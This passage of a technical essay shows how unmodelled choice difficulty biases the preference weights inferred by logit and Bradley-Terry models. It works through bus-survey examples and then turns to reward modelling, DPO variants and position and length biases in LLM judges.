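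Those two studies also made choosing hard in different ways. A memory task takes up capacity but doesn't make the question longer. Extra options and attributes give people more to skip, so the changes of strategy there aren't surprising. Near ties make choosing hard in a third way. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) vary the difficulty of risky choices through the gap in expected value (the average amount each option would pay), reasoning that choosing between closer values is more demanding. People should choose less predictably as this gap narrows even if the scale stays constant, so only a departure from that prediction would be evidence of extra noise.

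Difficulty can also make an option less attractive without adding noise or changing how people weigh attributes. In *Heterogeneity in Preferences Towards Complexity*, Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo (2015) estimated the effect of a lottery's number of possible outcomes separately from risk aversion. About half of their participants avoided lotteries with more outcomes, 17% sought them out, and a third were indifferent. The aversion weakened during the experiment. Researchers who leave it out of a model could mistake it for risk aversion, and those who compare early and late questions could mistake growing familiarity for a change in preferences.

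The Moffatt study also shows how much people differ in their response to complexity, which an average conceals. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026), in *Complex for Whom*, ask people how they perceive a decision problem and relate those perceptions to their choices. They find that one subset of participants who engage with the problem in a particular way can make the whole group's behaviour look anomalous.

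The same thing can happen in a test of proportional weights. Suppose the timetable halves the scale of 80% of the commuters and makes the other 20% choose on fare alone. Then 67% of the group choose the cheaper bus in the first question and 45% in the second, and a single logit gives a value of about 7 cents a minute. With enough answers, the test would correctly reject the noise-only account for the group. But 80% of the commuters would still pay 10 cents to save a minute, and the other 20% would pay nothing.

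## How unmodelled difficulty biases inferred weights

Ignoring differences in difficulty can bias the estimated taste weights, not just widen their margins of error. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed this for models of choices between two options. If the error variance differs between observations but the model assumes it is constant, the estimates stay wrong however many answers the researcher collects, and the usual standard errors are wrong too. Swait and Adamowicz, who cite this result, add that the bias increases when the variance depends on the same attributes as the utilities. This is usually the case here, because the options' attributes largely determine how hard they are to compare.

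In ordinary linear regression, unequal error variance leaves the estimated coefficients right on average. If people state an amount in dollars, the researcher sees both the average and the spread. But when they choose between two buses, she sees only the share who chose each one, which depends on the utility gap multiplied by the scale. When the scale differs between questions, so does the product $\mu\beta$, and no single set of weights can match all the shares.

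### Three questions about buses

Suppose a survey asks commuters three questions equally often. The commuters have the usual weights of 0.5 per dollar saved and 0.05 per minute saved. If we count money in units of $4 and time in units of 20 minutes, the weights are 2 and 1.

| Question | What the first bus offers | Difference (money, time) | Utility gap | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
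| Fare question | $4 cheaper | (1, 0) | 2 | 88.1% |
| Time question | 20 minutes faster | (0, 1) | 1 | 73.1% |
| Tie | $4 cheaper, 40 minutes slower | (1, −2) | 0 | 50% |

Write $s_F$, $s_T$ and $s_E$ for the observed shares in the fare question, the time question and the tie, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logit formula. Setting the derivatives of the log likelihood to zero gives two first-order conditions for the estimated weights $b_1$ and $b_2$:

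$$s_F + s_E = \sigma(b_1) + \sigma(b_1 - 2b_2)$$

$$s_T - 2s_E = \sigma(b_2) - 2\sigma(b_1 - 2b_2)$$

The observed shares are on the left and the predicted ones on the right. The fitted model therefore has to reproduce the total money and total time that commuters saved by their choices, but not any single share.

Two variations each change one question. In the first, the time question uses a timetable, which halves its scale, while the tie question still lists the minutes. In the second, the scale is 1 throughout, but 80% of commuters find the tie question too hard and take the cheaper bus. The rest split evenly, so 90% take the cheaper bus in total.

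| | Observed shares (fare, time, tie) | Estimated weights | Predicted shares | Ratio of weights | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit throughout | 88.1%, 73.1%, 50% | 2, 1 | 88.1%, 73.1%, 50% | 2 | 10 cents |
| Noisier time question | 88.1%, 62.2%, 50% | 1.72, 0.79 | 84.8%, 68.8%, 53.3% | 2.2 | 9.2 cents |
| Fare settles the tie | 88.1%, 73.1%, 90% | 2.68, 0.49 | 93.6%, 62.1%, 84.5% | 5.4 | 3.7 cents |

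The noisier time question lowers both weights and makes time look slightly less valuable than it is. The shortcut affects only one question in three but causes a much larger bias, cutting the estimated value of a minute by almost two thirds.

### What the fit converges to

More answers would bring the estimates closer to the weights in the table, not to the true ones. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), gives the general result. When no version of the model is true, maximum likelihood converges to the version closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the three questions, this is the average of

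$$s \ln\frac{s}{P} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-P}$$

where $s$ is the true share and $P$ the predicted one. The divergence is zero if the model gets every share right and positive otherwise.

Because this is an average over the questions in the survey, the "closest" weights depend on which questions the researcher asks. Suppose she asks the tie ten times as often as each of the other questions, hoping to learn more from close comparisons. If commuters settle the tie by fare, the estimated ratio rises from 5.4 to 7.4, and it would approach 7.9 if she asked the tie even more often. If the only problem is the noisier time question, the same change improves the estimated ratio from 2.2 to 2.02, because answers to the tie still show how much time is worth $4 to commuters. Asking more near ties therefore improves the estimate if difficulty only adds noise, but makes it worse if people settle them by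 a shortcut that favours one attribute.

Robust standard errors correct the margin of error around the value to which the estimates converge, but that value is still wrong. In a simulation on the Stata software blog, a misspecified probit (a model like the logit but with normal errors) produced estimates of a variable's average effect so far from the truth that tests rejected the true value every time, with or without robust standard errors.

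### When the ratio survives

Noise that is unrelated to the attributes has little effect on the ratio of the inferred weights. If half the commuters are distracted and their scale is 0.5 in all three questions, the fit returns weights of 1.44 and 0.72, a ratio of 1.99. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, found the same in simulations where the error variance depended on variables unrelated to the attributes. An ordinary probit underestimated both weights by 50%, so their ratio was right.

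A wrong assumption about the shape of the errors can also leave the ratio of the weights unchanged. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) proves this under conditions that hold, for instance, if each option's attributes are normally distributed and independent of the other options' attributes. In one simulation with eight options and true weights of 1, 2 and 1, a logit with the wrong error distribution gave 1.48, 2.99 and 1.49. But the theorem assumes that every option in every question has the same error distribution, so it doesn't cover noise that varies with difficulty. Choice experiments also usually give each attribute a few fixed levels, so the attributes aren't normally distributed.

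The ratio shifts when noise is correlated with a particular attribute. If the scale halves on the fare question instead of the time question, the estimated ratio is 1.8, and a minute appears to be worth 11 cents. A researcher who knows only that some questions were noisier can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

Predictions can be more robust than weights. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) reports that leaving out a relevant variable lowered the remaining variable's estimated weight from 1 to 0.66, but the remaining variable's average effect on the probability of choosing an option stayed at 0.129. The two variables were unrelated, so this result isn't guaranteed when difficulty depends on the attributes. In the bus survey with the noisier time question, the time weight is 21% too low, but the estimated effect of a small time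 saving, averaged over the three questions, is within 1% of the truth. The estimated effect of a small fare saving is 8% too high.

### Choosing a remedy

To remedy this, the researcher can model the difficulty, but she has to decide which questions it affects and how. The next table shows the ratio she would get from several treatments of the same data when the true ratio is 2.

| Treatment | Noisier time question | Fare settles the tie |
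|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Separate scale for the time question | 2 | grows without limit |
| Separate scale for the tie | 4 | 2 |
| Separate time weight for the tie | 4 | 2 |
| Tie counts one-tenth as much | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Tie left out | 4 | 2 |

Every remedy that recovers the right ratio in one column does worse than the ordinary logit in the other. If the researcher attributes the difficulty to the tie when it came from the timetable, she has to infer the value of time by comparing mistakes on the fare question with mistakes on the time question. People make more mistakes with a timetable, so her estimate of the value of time is too low.

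She can't tell from the answers which remedy to use, because the noisier time question produces exactly the shares she would see if commuters gave time a weight of 0.5 and guessed on the tie. The ordinary logit's poor fit shows that something is wrong, but not where. She needs outside evidence, such as a randomised change of layout, or more questions that vary difficulty and the attributes separately.

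A scale function assumes that difficulty changes only the noise, and that the researcher has the right measure of difficulty and the right curve relating it to noise. Entropy is highest at the tie, so a scale that depends on entropy might well attribute the extra noise to the tie even if the timetable caused it. When Keele and Park left one of two relevant variables out of the variance part of their model, it underestimated the weights by about 65%, compared with 50% for a model that ignored differences in variance. Including a substitute that had a correlation of 0.9 with the missing variable reduced the bias to 36%. Even with the correct model and 1,000 observations, the 95% confidence intervals for the taste weights contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. Keele and Park recommend bootstrapping the standard errors, which means estimating the model again on many random resamples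 of the data.

These models can also be hard to fit. *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (2015) reports that the usual algorithms often fail, and suggests changes to the search. The bus survey gives an extreme case if fare settles the tie and the tie has its own scale. The estimated weights then approach 2 and 1, while the scale for the tie goes to infinity. These weights are right, but the fitted model attributes the 90% share to an extraordinary ability to tell nearly equal buses apart. A very high estimated scale near a tie may therefore mean that people are using a shortcut.

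**Letting complexity change the weights** allows for a change of decision rule, but assumes that people's choices in easy questions reveal their real preferences. With a separate time weight for the tie, the estimates for the other questions are 2 and 1, and the time weight in the tie is −0.1, as if commuters ignored time. A separate fare weight of 4.2 for the tie would fit equally well. Either way, the researcher learns nothing about the easy-question weights from the tie, because the extra coefficient can fit the tie whatever those weights are. In a larger survey, hard questions would help her estimate them if she let the weights change smoothly with complexity and chose the right curve.

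**Down-weighting** multiplies a hard question's contribution to the log likelihood by a number below 1. It assumes that the easier questions are sound and contain enough information on their own. A moderate reduction may achieve little. When fare settles the tie, halving the hard question's weight only lowers the estimated ratio from 5.4 to 4.5, and even cutting the weight to one-tenth leaves the ratio at 2.9.

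Comparisons can be weighted without measuring their difficulty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the comparisons used to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's answers. It estimates how giving each comparison more weight would affect the model's performance on a set of tests, and chooses the weights to reduce a known bias. This requires tests with known right answers.

**Allowing "no preference" answers** changes the survey as well as the model. Kataria and Shogren (2010), in *Incomplete Preferences in Choice Experiments*, use an ordered logit, in which people choose an option only if its advantage, including the random error, exceeds a threshold $k$. With a utility gap of $V$ in favour of bus A, the probabilities are

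$$P_A = \sigma(V-k), \qquad P_B = \sigma(-V-k), \qquad P_{\text{none}} = 1 - P_A - P_B$$

In 2,000 simulated surveys, undecided people chose at random unless they could say they were undecided. When people were undecided in 84% of the answers, an ordinary logit's estimates of an attribute worth 100 averaged 111, and 90% of them fell between 35 and 194. The ordered logit's estimates averaged 100, with 90% between 77 and 123. When about a third of the answers were random, the ordinary logit's average was off by only 1%.

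That small bias is reassuring only if undecided people choose at random. In the bus survey, random choices in the tie would cause no bias, but choosing by fare causes a large one. If the 80% who take the cheaper bus ticked "no preference" instead, the remaining answers would split evenly and the bias would disappear.

The researcher still has to model the "no preference" answers properly. Bahamonde-Birke, Navarro and Ortúzar (2017), in *If you choose not to decide, you still have made a choice*, propose a method that works with any number of options. In their simulated data, it recovered the true parameters in most cases, whereas dropping the "no preference" answers or treating them as a refusal of every option did not.

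Kataria and Shogren's model also assumes that the threshold is the same for everyone and in both directions. In *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* (2010), Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar let it vary between people and with the conditions of the choice. They point out that survey designers often aim for options with similar choice probabilities, which puts many respondents close to indifference.

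A commuter may always choose the cheaper bus when the comparison gets hard. If she feels no indecision, she will never tick "no preference", and a flexible threshold still won't help. Others may tick it to avoid reading the timetable, even when one bus would suit them much better. The model would then treat a difficult comparison as a small difference in utility.

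## Close comparisons in preference data for AI systems

AI developers also infer what people want from their choices, and their standard model assumes that every choice is equally noisy. A person reads a prompt, such as a medical question, and two responses from a language model, and picks the better response. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score $r$. They assume that people choose response A over response B with probability

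$$P(A) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a two-option logit with a constant scale of 1. The reward replaces systematic utility, and a network computes it from the text instead of summing weighted attributes. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary for each prompt.

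Each comparison changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, close pairs therefore count for more than pairs the model already orders confidently. One minus that probability is 0.5 for a pair with equal scores and 0.1 if the model gave the chosen response 90%. It is 0.9 if the model gave the chosen response only 10%, so a careless answer to an easy question also changes the scores a lot.

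In the bus survey, noise that differed between questions led to a poor fit. A reward model can fit such differences by learning smaller reward gaps for noisier prompts. Suppose one response is better by 2 units, but a confusing prompt lowers people's scale from 1 to 0.5. They then pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its original behaviour. In the standard formula for this trade-off, training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing. Suppose the two responses were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 1. If confusion among the people comparing them shrinks the estimated gap from 2 to 1, the trained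 model gives the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%. It still favours the better response, but it learns less from prompts that people found confusing.

### Agreement and response times

People are inconsistent about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if, in every pair, they had an 80% chance of preferring one response and a 20% chance of preferring the other. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs judged "much better". A constant scale also predicts less consistency for close pairs, so these results don't contradict it.

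Repeated judgements by the same person are more useful alongside judgements by different people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that lasting differences between annotators account for the gap between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts herself. If two annotators disagree 50% of the time and one contradicts herself 32% of the time, lasting differences explain 18 of the 50 percentage points. This is another form of the earlier calculation for repeated questions, and it also counts a habitual shortcut as a difference in taste.

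Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether stated strength of preference predicts agreement in HelpSteer3, a public set of human judgements. They set aside one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases where the other annotators, at least two of them, all preferred the same response. The vote set aside matched theirs 96.4% of the time when their average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher. Perfect agreement across so many votes is unusual enough that it may reflect how the data were cleaned before release. Khorasani and colleagues add that the higher agreement at greater strength could come from larger reward gaps or from less noise.

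Response times offer information that choices don't. In drift-diffusion models, which psychologists use to explain decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a larger utility gap between the options leads to a faster choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong. If 99% of people choose the preferred response in one comparison and 99.9% do in another, telling the two apart takes a great many choices, but people should also choose faster in the second. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) introduced a training loss that combines choices and response times, designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards.

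*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. With simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with only 61% to 83% of the data. But response times didn't help in one of the more realistic tests, which used MultiPref, a set of judgements by 227 crowdworkers. This may be because the recorded times included rating and justifying the choices.

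Ranking comparisons by how well four annotators agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, while using the annotators' stated preference strength added a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Agreement is therefore useful, but this result doesn't show whether it reflects a large gap between the options, little noise in the judgments, or similar tastes among annotators.

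### Letting the noise vary by prompt

Some training methods allow the amount of noise to differ between comparisons. Most of them modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model.

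Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, multiply the reward gap by a number that depends on the prompt $x$:

$$P(A) = \sigma\big(\mu(x)(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \mu(x) = -a \ln \frac{H(x)}{H_{\max}}$$

The scale $\mu(x)$ is derived from a "dispersion index" of how much people disagree about the answers to a prompt. $H(x)$ is the entropy of the language model's predictions of each next word or word fragment, averaged over the two responses, and $H_{\max}$ is its highest possible value. The constant $a$ is set so that the average scale is 1. A prompt with a quarter of the maximum entropy has twice the scale of a prompt with half the maximum. In the paper's data, "What is the capital of Kentucky?" has a high scale and "How do you get over a fear?" has a low one.

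Chen and colleagues' entropy measures how many ways there are to continue a text, while Swait and Adamowicz's comes from the predicted choice between the options. The question about fear has many good answers, but choosing between two responses is still easy if one is rude. Chen and colleagues also assume that higher entropy means more noise, whereas Swait and Adamowicz estimated the direction of the effect and found that noise usually fell as options approached a tie.

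MallowsPO improved modestly on DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, small models trained with the two versions of MallowsPO beat those trained with DPO in 51% to 58% of comparisons on data similar to their training data. For a larger model, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 42.6% to 43.1%. Chen and colleagues left open why the method helps.

Khorasani and colleagues instead learn the scale from stated strengths of preference. They first train five preliminary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each model to calculate reward gaps for the prompts it hasn't seen. A small network then looks for features of prompts where these gaps fall short of what the stated strengths would suggest, and assigns those prompts a noise level $q$ between 0.5 and 2. Final training uses

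$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - k}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $k$ is the stated strength, from 1 to 3. With another reward model as the judge, the best version beat the same method with constant noise in 57.7% of 800 comparisons (95% confidence interval 54% to 61%).

This is evidence that a varying scale is useful, but Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures noise in people's judgements. It could also reflect errors in the preliminary models. They prove that prompts whose responses vary more in length can appear noisier even when nothing else differs, and their best version corrects for length. Also, 97% of prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to distinguish a small gap from a high noise level. Stated strengths could identify a prompt's noise if the prompt had several suitable comparisons, but only 12 of 22,756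 prompts do.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports simulations in which a method that learned from preferences performed well with 10% more noise than usual, but worse when the noise doubled.

### Length, position and style

A reward model that allows for unequal noise still assumes that people or AI judges decide close pairs by quality. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and can easily test whether order affects their choices by showing them the same pair in both orders.

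In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), LLM judges compared pairs of similar answers that a single model had written to the same question. All the judges showed a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer, but they always declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the time, although the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. When the models had to keep every summary close to 10% of the article's length, the longer summary still won 57% of the time.

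With length controlled, position strongly affected the verdicts. The judges had to pick a winner, and reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent combination of judge and layout and 53% for the least consistent. A judge that guessed at random would change its verdict on 50% of pairs, but it would favour the first and second positions equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge with the 53% rate, instead picked the first summary in both orders about 52 times as often as the second when the article came before the summaries. When the article came after them, it picked the second 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations, the favoured position was the one next to the article.

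Zarei and colleagues think the judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. The direction of the bias fits this well, but their evidence that closeness causes it is weaker. The pairs on which judges changed their verdict had an average similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the other pairs. The summaries in every pair were very similar, so the study had little contrast between close and easy comparisons.

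*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger link between position bias and the quality gap, and only a weak effect of length, in over 150,000 judgements by 15 AI judges. However, it measured the gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted a pair as a tie, worth half a win, if the verdict changed with the order. A model with a win rate of 95% can therefore have at most 10% of such pairs. This means that a large measured gap must come with mostly consistent verdicts, whatever causes the inconsistency.

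An outside measure of quality avoids this problem. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), a language model compared scientific papers that reviewers had already scored. The model's judgements were more consistent when the review scores were further apart, but the effect was weak. The researchers deliberately chose pairs that differed substantially in quality, which left out the closest comparisons, where position should matter most.

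Style may also sway judges, even when one answer is clearly wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the correct answer came from the weaker model, judges often picked it less than 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so noise alone can't explain this. The researchers suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. But problems that only the weaker model solves are probably unusual, and the judge may make the same mistake as the stronger model.

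A judge that settles close pairs by position affects a reward model differently from one that settles them by length. If developers randomise the order, a judge that always picks the first response on close pairs gives each response half the wins. This is equivalent to random choice, so it lowers the scale for those pairs without favouring any kind of response. Randomising the order doesn't help with length, because the judge picks the longer response in either position. The reward model therefore learns to score longer responses higher, just as commuters who settled ties by fare made their time look much less valuable than it was.

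Zarei and colleagues let judges declare a tie and asked them to consider each criterion before deciding, which reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. They measured whether the judges were consistent, but not whether people would have agreed with them.

### Difficult examples in training

Developers can also leave out difficult comparisons. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models by DPO on half of the data and calculated the loss for each comparison in the other half. They called comparisons with a high loss difficult. The loss is 0.69 when the model favours neither response, and higher only when it favours the response that the person rejected. The most difficult comparisons are therefore the ones where the model most strongly favours the rejected response, and these may or may not be close pairs.

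Training on only the easiest half of the comparisons worked much better than using them all. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark rose from 15% to 27% for one model and from 18% to 25% for another. Gao and colleagues also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons in a different data set. This didn't help, so mislabelling is unlikely to be the main problem. However, if the labels on near ties were arbitrary, they would be just as uninformative after reversal.

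Gao and colleagues argue that these examples are too hard for the model to learn from. They found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while a model with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. If noisy labels were the only problem, the best share should depend less on model size, unless small models are more easily misled by noise.

Better benchmark performance doesn't mean that the rewards are closer to what people want. Dropping hard comparisons removes the effect of any shortcuts people used on them, but also removes any information they contain about fine trade-offs.

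### When the model of human choice is wrong

Research on robots that infer goals from human behaviour raised the same problem earlier. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

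Irrational behaviour need not be a problem if the robot's model of people accounts for it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some kinds of irrationality helped the robot infer rewards and others hindered it. Wrongly assuming that people choose by a logit rule impaired inference far more than any of the irrationalities did. For example, a shortsighted person may walk towards a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes logit choice will infer that the distant reward is worth little to her.

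Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a slightly wrong model of choice can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, because one can construct small biases in behaviour that produce them. They also give conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under these conditions, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

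### Why uncertain decisions can be informative

The case for keeping hard decisions in the data is that easy ones may reveal nothing about a trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treatment has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. The doctor should treat the patient when

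$$q \ge c$$

A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has a $c$ of 0.1. If every patient's probability is 0 or 1, she makes the same decisions as a doctor with any other $c$, so we can't learn how she weighs the two mistakes. But if she treats patients at 11% and not at 9%, we know that $c$ is between 0.09 and 0.11. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed is proportional to

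$$\frac{1}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error we will accept and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many in an ordinary logit.

This result relies on strong assumptions. There are two possible actions, and the right one is always better than the wrong one. The observer knows how the evidence relates to the truth, and so knows $q$ for every patient. The doctor minimises her expected cost without random error. Laidlaw and Russell relax the last assumption by letting her use the best rule from a limited set, as when she ignores some test results. The observer can still recover $c$ if he knows the set. Otherwise, he needs further conditions on the sets she might be using.

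"Uncertain" here means that the doctor doesn't know the facts, not that she chooses erratically. Still, the most informative patients are those near the threshold, where treating and not treating have almost the same expected harm, because the doctor is assumed to settle these near ties by weighing the harms. Suppose she instead sends home everyone whose probability of a heart attack is between 5% and 15%, because unclear cases take too long to think through. Her decisions would then switch at 15%, and an observer would conclude that she considers a missed heart attack only 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she really considers it nine times as bad.
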